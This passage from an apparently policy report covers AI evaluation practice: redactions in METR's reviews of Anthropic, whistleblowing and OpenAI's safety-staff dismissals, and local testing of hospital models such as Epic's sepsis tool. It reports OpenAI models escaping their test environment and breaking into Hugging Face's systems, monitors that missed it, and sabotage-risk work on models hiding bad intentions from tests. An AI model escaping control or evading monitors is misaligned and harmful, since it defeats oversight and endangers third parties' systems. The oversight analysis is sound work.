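| What METR saw | Models and internal information from four companies | One internal report | Internal data and staff at Anthropic |
| Power to block publication | None, but a company could leave silently | Full veto | METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely |
| Power to redact | A company's own non-public information | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
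| What happened | Some supporting details removed | Nothing removed from the review | Most of the key evidence removed |

The report written under the worst terms was published in full, while the one that followed the deepest access had the most removed. This is because a short review of one document contains little that a competitor could use, and eleven weeks with internal research data produces a great deal. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the November assessment. A veto is still the worst of these terms, because a company can use it to keep the public from learning that a report exists.

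### What a redaction statement tells readers

At the top of each report, METR briefly states whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. In May it wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose both facts, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

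This showed readers that the published figures were only part of the case. The main public measurement, which used Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A reader with only these numbers might have found METR's estimate of two rather bold. The statement also caused Anthropic some embarrassment, since both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa put the redactions in their headlines, and a developer that expects such headlines has a reason to redact less.

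Readers must still rely heavily on the evaluator, who decides which redactions are important. In May, METR called this "a subjective judgment call". Companies had removed several details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not think these redactions were important enough to mention in the statement.

The statement also covers only what somebody cut from the text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found no redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But that report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. The October review had no redactions either, although the examples that changed the reviewers' minds were not public. The statement would be more useful if it separately covered what the company removed from the evaluator's report, what non-public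 evidence the evaluator relied on, and what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

Evaluators may also leave things out themselves. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the May report. It had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solid nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions. In November it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can't learn from a redaction statement how much an evaluator held back for this reason, but they at least have a reason to ask if the evaluator admits to the pressure.

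A report can also leave out a planned test that never took place, without any redaction. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic withdrew a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the check when it was withdrawn, and its report disclosed the withdrawal. Without that disclosure, readers would not have known that the check had been planned.

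METR has shown how an evaluator can do more than declare redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, it considered four things about the passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report:

- their general nature and extent
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether the company had struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in knowing
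- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed five redactions in Anthropic's report. METR thought that publishing the redacted text would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have stayed in. It would have changed one label from "public safety" to "public safety and operational security". An evaluator can check redactions this way only if it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did.

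### Why developers redact, and what evaluators reply

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions as a way to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. There is a safety argument for this as well as a commercial one, because if fast AI research is dangerous, a report on the risks of that speed should not include details that would help competitors match it.

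Government evaluators accept some secrecy too. ISED says evaluators should be transparent by default but withhold dangerous technical material, methods for getting past safeguards, and some test questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and later scores then show little. Evaluators can instead publish how they wrote and checked the questions, along with a few harmless examples.

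Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the case for publishing more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but does not want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Nobody has settled methods yet for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a bare verdict is worth little. Publishing the evidence would have three benefits:

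- Developers could learn from each other's safety work, which is difficult for them to share privately for legal and social reasons.
- Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from fast progress, could help to set standards.
- Readers could tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one.

Cotra concedes that redactions and lack of time make full transparency impossible. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

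Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, because Cotra wants evidence about risk and Anthropic mostly wants to protect evidence about technique. In November, however, the same data provided both. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR wrote it had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers could not check this alarming conclusion. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report.

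Competition is a weaker excuse for withholding information when a company is wording its own conclusions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more, since the private estimate was just under two. The suggested wording seems unlikely to have revealed a trade secret.

A company can publish part of the evidence. A ratio can show how much faster progress has become without revealing the raw figures, and the company could release older data once they have no commercial value. If some detail has to stay secret, an outsider who has seen it can confirm that it exists and is adequate. When Reed and colleagues scored reports, they counted an element withheld for security reasons as present if a third party vouched for it.

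### Different versions for different readers

Much of the conflict over redactions comes from trying to write one document for everybody. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. An arrangement for a large developer or a hiring vendor could look like this:

| Version | Who gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The evaluated company and the oversight body | All findings and evidence, including faults and the steps that reproduce them |
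| Relevant parts | Customers, sector regulators and other evaluators who need them for a decision | Findings about their own use of the tool, the conditions under which these hold, and what to change |
| Public statement | Everyone | The claim, version, uncertainty and untested conditions, conflicts of interest, redactions and unresolved disputes |

The oversight body should get the full report directly from the evaluator. It can then check that the public statement matches the evidence, which readers of the public version can't do. It seems sensible to withhold only one thing from the company's copy, the identities of employees who spoke to the evaluator in confidence. In the hiring case, the employer would receive its own impact ratio and the settings that produced it, while details of the vendor's design would go only to the vendor and the oversight body.

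Most AI evaluations have no oversight body yet. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress obtain the full November report, by subpoena if necessary. That may work once for a report of national importance, but it would hardly work routinely. Until oversight bodies exist, a second evaluator, or a board committee that doesn't report to the chief executive, could read the full version and confirm publicly that the short version reflects it accurately.

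The main danger of having several versions of a report is that they become inconsistent. The public statement can leave out evidence, but it should give the same conclusion as the full report, with the same degree of confidence. Anthropic's two accounts of its research speed in August did not meet this standard.

The public statement should also remain accurate when shortened, since most people will read only a sentence of it. AP (2026) summarized the November finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, compared it with a period of 19 months, and considered the link to broader abilities uncertain. AP's summary is fair for its length, but broader than the finding. An evaluator can reduce this problem by putting the range and the main condition in the same sentence as the number.

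### When the company disagrees

The vendor objects to the draft, saying that the firm counted 15 women who had withdrawn their applications, that the employer chose the cut-off score, and that 0.6 is misleading because the sample is small. Checking the records will settle the number of withdrawals. The objection about the cut-off score concerns responsibility, and the report can state who set it. The objection to the sample size is partly right, and the interval already addresses it.

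Reed and colleagues followed a procedure that other evaluators could adapt. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately. All three authors then discussed the differences, and took a vote in the few cases where they could not agree. They sent a summary with their reasons to each company's safety team, considered the replies, and recorded the disagreements in an appendix. For an evaluation with more at stake, the steps could be:

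1. The evaluator sends the company a draft with a fixed deadline, for example two weeks. Silence does not delay publication.
2. The company marks factual errors and confidential passages, and gives a reason for each.
3. The evaluator corrects the errors and logs every change that affects a finding.
4. If the company supplies new evidence, the evaluator weighs it and reports whether it changed the finding.
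5. If they still disagree, the report carries the finding, the company's reply, and how much the dispute matters to the overall conclusion.
6. For a dispute that could change the conclusion, the oversight body asks someone else to examine the evidence or repeat the test.

METR tried parts of this in its March review. It labelled each disagreement as minor, significant or critical, depending on whether the disagreement could change Anthropic's main conclusion, and found none that was critical. It also marked issues it had dropped because of information Anthropic supplied privately. Marking them was honest, but readers can't judge the information.

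In one such exchange, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers would not have learned of the second change if METR had simply deleted the issue from its report.

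Some disputes persist because the two sides read the same standard differently. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress. It requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI to be plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on only the public version of METR's assessment. More data would narrow this dispute, but someone also has to decide what "plausibly" requires. It would be better to decide this before the next measurement, and not to leave the decision to the company alone.

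### Why "insufficient evidence" must be a possible result

Suppose the employer also wants a finding for its warehouse jobs alone, where 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women reached interview. The ratio is 0.75, just below the line, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.5, so the tool might strongly favour either men or women. If the firm has to choose between "pass" and "fail", its verdict will depend almost entirely on chance, and one more woman at interview would turn a fail into a pass.

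If the only possible findings are "safe" and "unsafe", a company can also gain by holding back evidence. An evaluator who sees little will find few faults, and may feel unable to call the tool unsafe without proof. A third finding, "insufficient evidence", lets the evaluator withhold approval without claiming that the tool is unsafe. It also prevents a weak test from being reported as evidence of safety.

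A report needs to allow for two separate findings, that a claim is false and that the argument given does not show it to be true. METR already uses findings of the second kind. In March it marked its view as "Uncertain" on whether Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests. In May METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but not the argument for it.

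Evaluators could also misuse this result to avoid upsetting a client, and a company could describe it as "no problems found". The report should therefore state why the evidence was insufficient and what would be enough. For the warehouse jobs, 20 applicants are too few, and more records are needed. If the vendor had refused to supply data that it holds, the report should give that refusal as the reason. The evaluator should also report which way the evidence leans. For the employer's 400 applicants together, the interval leaves some doubt about whether the ratio is really below 0.8, but it would be misleading to give that result the same label as the warehouse figure.

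## How people and organisations notice, pass on and act on risks

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. In late May, after these warnings, OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation run, by its own account, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The company disclosed the breach in July.

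Reporters looked for these warnings after the breach, so the story may make the executives look worse than they were. The heads of a large company receive many warnings, and warnings about problems that never happen rarely make the news. A fairer test is whether the executives gave this warning a considered answer. The reply the Times describes addressed the schedule but not the risk.

### The path of a warning

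A warning has to get through five steps before it makes anyone safer.

| Step | Typical failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | The people looking don't know the field well enough to recognise the problem | Users keep finding faults that no test covered | Testers who know the field, and monitoring that somebody reads |
| They record it | The concern stays in a conversation | People remember it differently and nobody can produce it | A short dated entry with the evidence attached |
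| They raise it | They fear for their job or don't know whom to tell | Managers first read of it in a resignation letter or a newspaper | A named recipient, and a second channel that bypasses the line manager |
| Someone decides | Everyone who hears it can advise, but nobody can stop the launch | Minutes "note" the concern without accepting or rejecting it | One person who must decide in writing by a set date |
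| Someone checks | Nobody tests the fix | An entry marked "closed" with no test result | A new test by someone who did not make the fix |

Suppose a recruiter notices that the hiring tool gave low scores to four strong applicants who had been carers. If the recruiter only mentions it over lunch, probably no one will act on it. A note with the four application numbers, the date and the software version would let someone else investigate. The recruiter's manager might then pass the note to the vendor, which replies that the employer chose the cut-off score. Both would be partly right, and the tool would go on rejecting carers. The employer can prevent this by deciding who may switch the tool off before it is installed.

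OpenAI has since worked on the first step. When it replayed the events with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. An early flag also helps only if the person who receives it can stop the run, and in May the run continued even though OpenAI knew about the escapes.

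Staff may also not know who can halt a test. Employees said that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive was not deeply involved, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times story. Delegating these decisions is normal in a large company, but staff need to know which of the two executives can halt a test. Independent security researchers also said that OpenAI at first did not take their reports of flaws seriously. OpenAI replied that it takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once on flaws that outsiders report.

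### What people who do this work report

Interviews suggest that companies often put launch dates ahead of ethical concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and found it hard to express their concerns as numbers when their employers rewarded meeting numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Those who raised problems anyway took a considerable personal risk.

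Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI and reviewed the software available to them. They found plenty of tools for setting standards and measuring how a system performs, but less support for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results. Better tests will not help much if auditors miss a harm beforehand or nobody acts on what the tests find.

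*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022) reports a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams had trouble deciding which groups of people to examine, partly because they had little contact with those groups or with domain experts. In the hiring case, a programmer might treat a two-year gap in a CV as missing data, while a recruiter would guess that the applicant had been ill or on parental leave. The study also found that business priorities led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised people.

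The participants were small groups of volunteers, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to be interviewed. The studies are good evidence that the obstacles exist, but not of how often they stop a serious warning. All three predate the embedded assessments of 2026, so they cannot show whether outsiders with access to staff are more likely to be listened to.

### Who helps to write the list of risks

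Organisations find it easier to notice risks they have already listed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that early planning determines which kinds of harm get attention, whom the organisation consults and how much risk it will accept. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

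People can contribute to an evaluation and still have little influence over what counts as a risk. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. This was a larger role than in earlier exercises, where Kenya had only annotated data. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. They distinguish between supplying content, such as tasks and languages, and setting the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. A team that controls only the content can add a scam common in Nairobi but cannot decide how serious a successful scam is.

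Before it settles the scope, an employer can check for missing risks with little effort by asking recruiters, a carers' group and a few past applicants what its draft list leaves out. It should also record which suggestions it rejected and why. Otherwise, if somebody reports low scores for carers a year later, nobody will know whether the employer overlooked the risk or decided to accept it.

### Bias in expert judgement

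Irrelevant information can affect an expert's verdict on a warning. Forensic scientists have studied this problem for longer than AI evaluators have. In 2006 the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had each judged to match years earlier, and told them the prints came from a well-known case in which the FBI had identified the wrong man. Four of the five changed their verdict.

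Dror and Hampikian (2011) found a similar effect with DNA. The original analysts in a rape case knew other details of the case and concluded that one suspect's DNA could be in a mixed sample. When 17 other analysts examined the same data without those details, only one agreed. Both studies are small, and some of the DNA analysts might have disagreed with the first laboratory anyway.

*Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making* (Dror, 2020) describes eight sources of bias, including irrelevant background information, expectations from earlier cases and pressure from the expert's organisation. Dror argues that these affect honest and competent people too, and that nobody can overcome them just by knowing about them. In an experiment that supports this, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and let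 some believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

Someone who reads a model's transcripts is in a similar position, because the material is ambiguous and the reader often knows what the developer has concluded and when it wants to release the model. But most of the experimental evidence comes from other fields.

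| Effect | Evidence from other fields | Evidence about people who assess AI |
|---|---|---|
| Background information changes a verdict | Experiments with fingerprint and DNA experts | Inferred |
| Evaluators favour whoever hired them | The experiment with forensic psychologists, and the one with factory auditors in Gujarat | Inferred |
| Experts disagree about the same material | Forensic studies, among others | Shown for a related task: Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately about papers on AI benchmarks |
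| People misjudge how much AI helps them | Not applicable | Shown for programmers in a METR trial |
| Unwelcome answers get extra scrutiny | Studies of how people test their own beliefs | One documented case, Anthropic's staff survey |

In the METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed the AI tools of early 2025 had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The trial tested users rather than evaluators. Anthropic could have avoided singling out the higher answers in its survey by having an interviewer who did not know the answers follow up with a random sample of the 16 survey participants.

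Blind review reduces the influence of irrelevant information. The reviewer of a transcript first learns what the agent had permission to do, because they cannot recognise misbehaviour without knowing that. They do not see the model's name, the developer's conclusion or other reviewers' verdicts until they have written down a judgement. They may then revise it, and the file keeps both versions. An evaluator working in a developer's office will almost certainly know whose model it is, so a colleague elsewhere may be better placed to do the blind review.

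Proficiency tests measure how often reviewers are correct. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its analysts' normal work, so the analysts don't know when they are being tested. An AI evaluator could similarly hide 20 transcripts with known misbehaviour among several hundred others. If the reviewers find 14 of the 20, they probably catch around 70 per cent of misbehaviour, though with so few cases the plausible range is about 48 to 85 per cent. If they also report seven real cases, the true number is probably nearer ten. This estimate assumes the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones.

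### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. OpenAI first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

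Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was the job, and the policies were still taking shape |
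| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and an effort across companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Balesni removed sensitive details, kept managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager who helped to lead work on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | The company had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang had asked for its removal and reported an accidental click within minutes |

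OpenAI told Forlini that the dismissals were for a broader pattern of misconduct and did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, though many people understood the dispute to be about leaks to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". METR declined to comment. Constantin reported in October that OpenAI had also checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

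The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because employees can act in good faith and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient. Disappearing messages prove little either way. Many people use them for privacy, but they also destroy the record that could have shown whether the employees had shared secrets. OpenAI could support its case without publishing anything confidential by showing an independent person the written rules in force at the time, the messages or actions that broke them, and how it treated other staff who did the same.

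Korbak and two colleagues write that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. That is plausible, but nobody has published data on it, and the three have an obvious interest in the claim. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November, but its agreement with Apollo Research lets the evaluators speak freely only to approved employees. A list of approved employees at least gives staff the clarity the three had asked for, but it also lets the company decide which employees the evaluators hear from. A better rule would let any employee take a safety concern to the evaluators without approval, and require approval for everything else.

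### What the law protects

A company can silence staff without firing them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him over safety warnings, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Retaliation is only alleged in these two dismissals, and outsiders would find it hard to tell from an ordinary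 dismissal.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Protection for private-sector employees generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. An employee who warns that a lawful test is dangerous may therefore have no protection.

California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues criticise it for protecting only safety warnings about catastrophes that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not protect a recruiter or an office manager who noticed a problem. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities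 and certain people inside the company. That list does not include METR or Redwood Research, so the law would probably not have protected the three researchers' conversations with them, even if those conversations had been about a catastrophic danger.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. The amendment could therefore protect some outside evaluators, since some work under contract to the developer.

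Some employers will object that a vague standard protects staff who leak trade secrets over a difference of opinion. This objection is weaker for reports to a government body, which can keep them confidential, than for posts on social media. Federal employees have also worked under the same standard for decades. Congress has been slow to pass any binding rules. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

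### Where to take a warning, and what each recipient can compel

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out three places to take a serious finding. They differ mainly in what the recipient can force a company to do.

| Recipient | What they can compel | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior employee | Whatever the company has authorised, for example a fix, a pause or a new test | The chief executive can overrule them, and they face the same release date as everyone else |
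| The board or a similar body | Answers and documents from management, and in some cases a delay or an outside review | It meets rarely and depends on management for its information |
| A government agency | Only what the law provides, from nothing to a fine or a ban | It may lack the expertise or the legal power, and it may act too late |

The senior employee can act fastest, so most findings should go to that person first. The role works only if it includes the power to stop a launch, because otherwise the employee can only advise. A company may reasonably worry that a cautious person with this power would block everything. It could let safety staff halt a test for 24 hours on their own authority and require the senior employee to approve any longer halt. A false alarm would then delay the test by a day, which is a small loss compared with a break-in at another company.

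Boards can do more than they usually do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report. But a board that hears only from management may never learn of a warning that management has rejected. The three OpenAI researchers wrote to the company's oversight groups only after they had lost their jobs. Evaluators and safety staff therefore need a way to reach the board directly.

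The power to act on risks varies most among government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute could not delay GPT-5.5, while the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Individual members of Congress can only make requests, although a committee can issue a subpoena. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the breach, with answers due by 13 November. They also asked it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, in August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

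An evaluator who finds a flaw in a company's monitoring should contact the three in that order, and go to the government only if the others have failed. That is too slow if a model is attacking someone else's computers. In that case, the evaluator should be able to alert all three, and the victim, at once.

### Owners and deadlines

Most findings that lead to nothing do not meet open refusal. People agree that the problem is serious and assume that someone else is dealing with it. The evaluation firm could write "the employer should investigate low scores for carers", and everybody at the employer could approve the sentence without doing anything. An entry like this one is harder to ignore:

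| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In 24 of 30 paired applications, the one with a gap for care work scored lower |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can switch off the tool |
| Decision | Stop using the tool, have a recruiter read every application with a gap, or carry on and give the reason |
| Deadline | 14 days |
| If nobody decides | The tool stops rejecting applicants with gaps automatically |
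| Check | The firm resubmits the 30 pairs after any fix |

The fifth line probably matters most. In many organisations, the tool stays in use if nobody decides by the deadline, so the person who wants to keep it gains by waiting. Suspending the tool when the deadline passes gives its owner a reason to decide. The employer should reserve this rule for findings above a severity it has defined in advance, because otherwise minor complaints could shut down the tool every week.

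Large developers can also make part of their response public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making the senior employee formally accountable for the response, and having the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, how it plans to do so and its progress. The evaluators' quarterly reports would list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. A developer with good reasons to reject a recommendation could give them in these reports. If an item appears in three consecutive reports without a reason, the board can ask about that item.

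## Evaluating a tool where it is used, and evaluating it again

When a hospital buys software to predict which patients are becoming dangerously ill, the vendor's accuracy figures come from other hospitals' patients, and sometimes from an older version of the software. To learn how well the software works on its own wards, the hospital has to test it there, and again after the software or the wards change.

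### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to die of it if they get antibiotics late. Epic, which makes health record software that many American hospitals use, built in a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect.

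*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have not treated in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

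Part of the gap probably arose because Epic's definition of the start of sepsis depended on when clinicians had begun to treat it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it may have "predicted" cases that doctors already suspected.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. A hospital can choose a better threshold, but that would not have improved the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Retraining the model could have improved it. The study also covered only one hospital system, so other hospitals may have had better results.

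In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis starts, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and begun to recommend that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an earlier version and shouldn't be used to judge the current one. But a hospital that trains the model on its own data will have a version that no other hospital has tested, so it needs a local test even more than before.

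### How many hospitals test their tools

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses survey answers from 2,425 US hospitals. In 2023, 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. About four in ten hospitals that used models therefore relied on accuracy figures from elsewhere or had none.

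Hospitals were less likely to test locally if they had not developed their own models, had low operating margins, or did not belong to a larger health system. Hospitals that can build models have staff who can test them, but those that buy models need testing more because they know less about how the models work. Most hospitals that use models buy them, since 79 per cent had models from the company that supplied their health records.

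By 2024 the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71 per cent, according to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department. Most of them reported evaluating models for accuracy and bias and checking them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Both sets of figures are self-reported. A hospital that once looked at 20 patients' scores could give the same answer as one that ran a year-long study, so the figures probably overstate how much serious testing hospitals do.

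Most hospitals use these models to predict how inpatients' health will develop, but ASTP found that the fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling. If a scheduling model double-books the patients it expects to miss their appointments, those who do come will wait longer, and they may disproportionately be people with unreliable transport or inflexible jobs. Hospitals could miss such problems if they skip the test for billing and scheduling tools because these seem harmless.

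### From the vendor's figures to the ward

Take an invented hospital with 12,000 admissions a year, 480 of them with sepsis, that is thinking of buying a model like Epic's.

The hospital should ask the vendor which version it tested, where and when, what counted as sepsis, and how early the alerts came. It also needs results for different groups of patients, a list of known faults, and the share of sepsis cases the model finds at the threshold the hospital would use. The hospital cannot work out from a single AUC how many alerts its nurses would get.

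Differences between the two settings in equipment, record-keeping and patients all matter, but it is easiest to calculate the effect of how common the condition is. At the University of Michigan, where nearly 7 per cent of stays involved sepsis, about one alert in eight was correct. In the invented hospital, 4 per cent of stays involve sepsis. If the model found the same share of cases there and raised false alarms for the same share of other patients, only about one alert in 13 would be correct. Nurses would then have more reason to ignore the model, even though it was no worse.

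The hospital then tests the model on its own records of last year's patients. It must give the model only what staff had entered by the time of each prediction, because records often contain later corrections. Two clinicians should separately review a sample of cases to decide which patients had sepsis, since billing codes can be wrong.

A bias test also has to measure the right outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a tool that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A test that only compared predicted with actual costs could have missed the problem.

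For the next few months, the model runs in the background, scoring current patients without showing the scores to the staff treating them. This "silent trial" can reveal problems that do not show up in old records, such as laboratory results that reach the model two hours late. It also lets the hospital count the alerts and check how many would have come before a doctor suspected sepsis. At the University of Michigan's rates, there would be about six alerts a day. Three months would include about 120 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the share the model detects to within about nine percentage points.

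The hospital should decide before the trial what the people running it will do if they see a high score for a patient whom nobody is treating. They could look at scores only after patients have gone home, or pass on the most extreme ones and accept a slightly less clean test. A silent trial also can't show whether staff will respond well to alerts. The hospital can learn that by introducing alerts on a few wards first and comparing those wards with the others.

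**Each tool should have an owner.** In ASTP's survey, three-quarters of hospitals said several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Involving several committees brings in more expertise, but one person, perhaps the head of intensive care, should have the authority to switch the tool off, and any new use should require that person's approval.

### What a buyer needs in the contract

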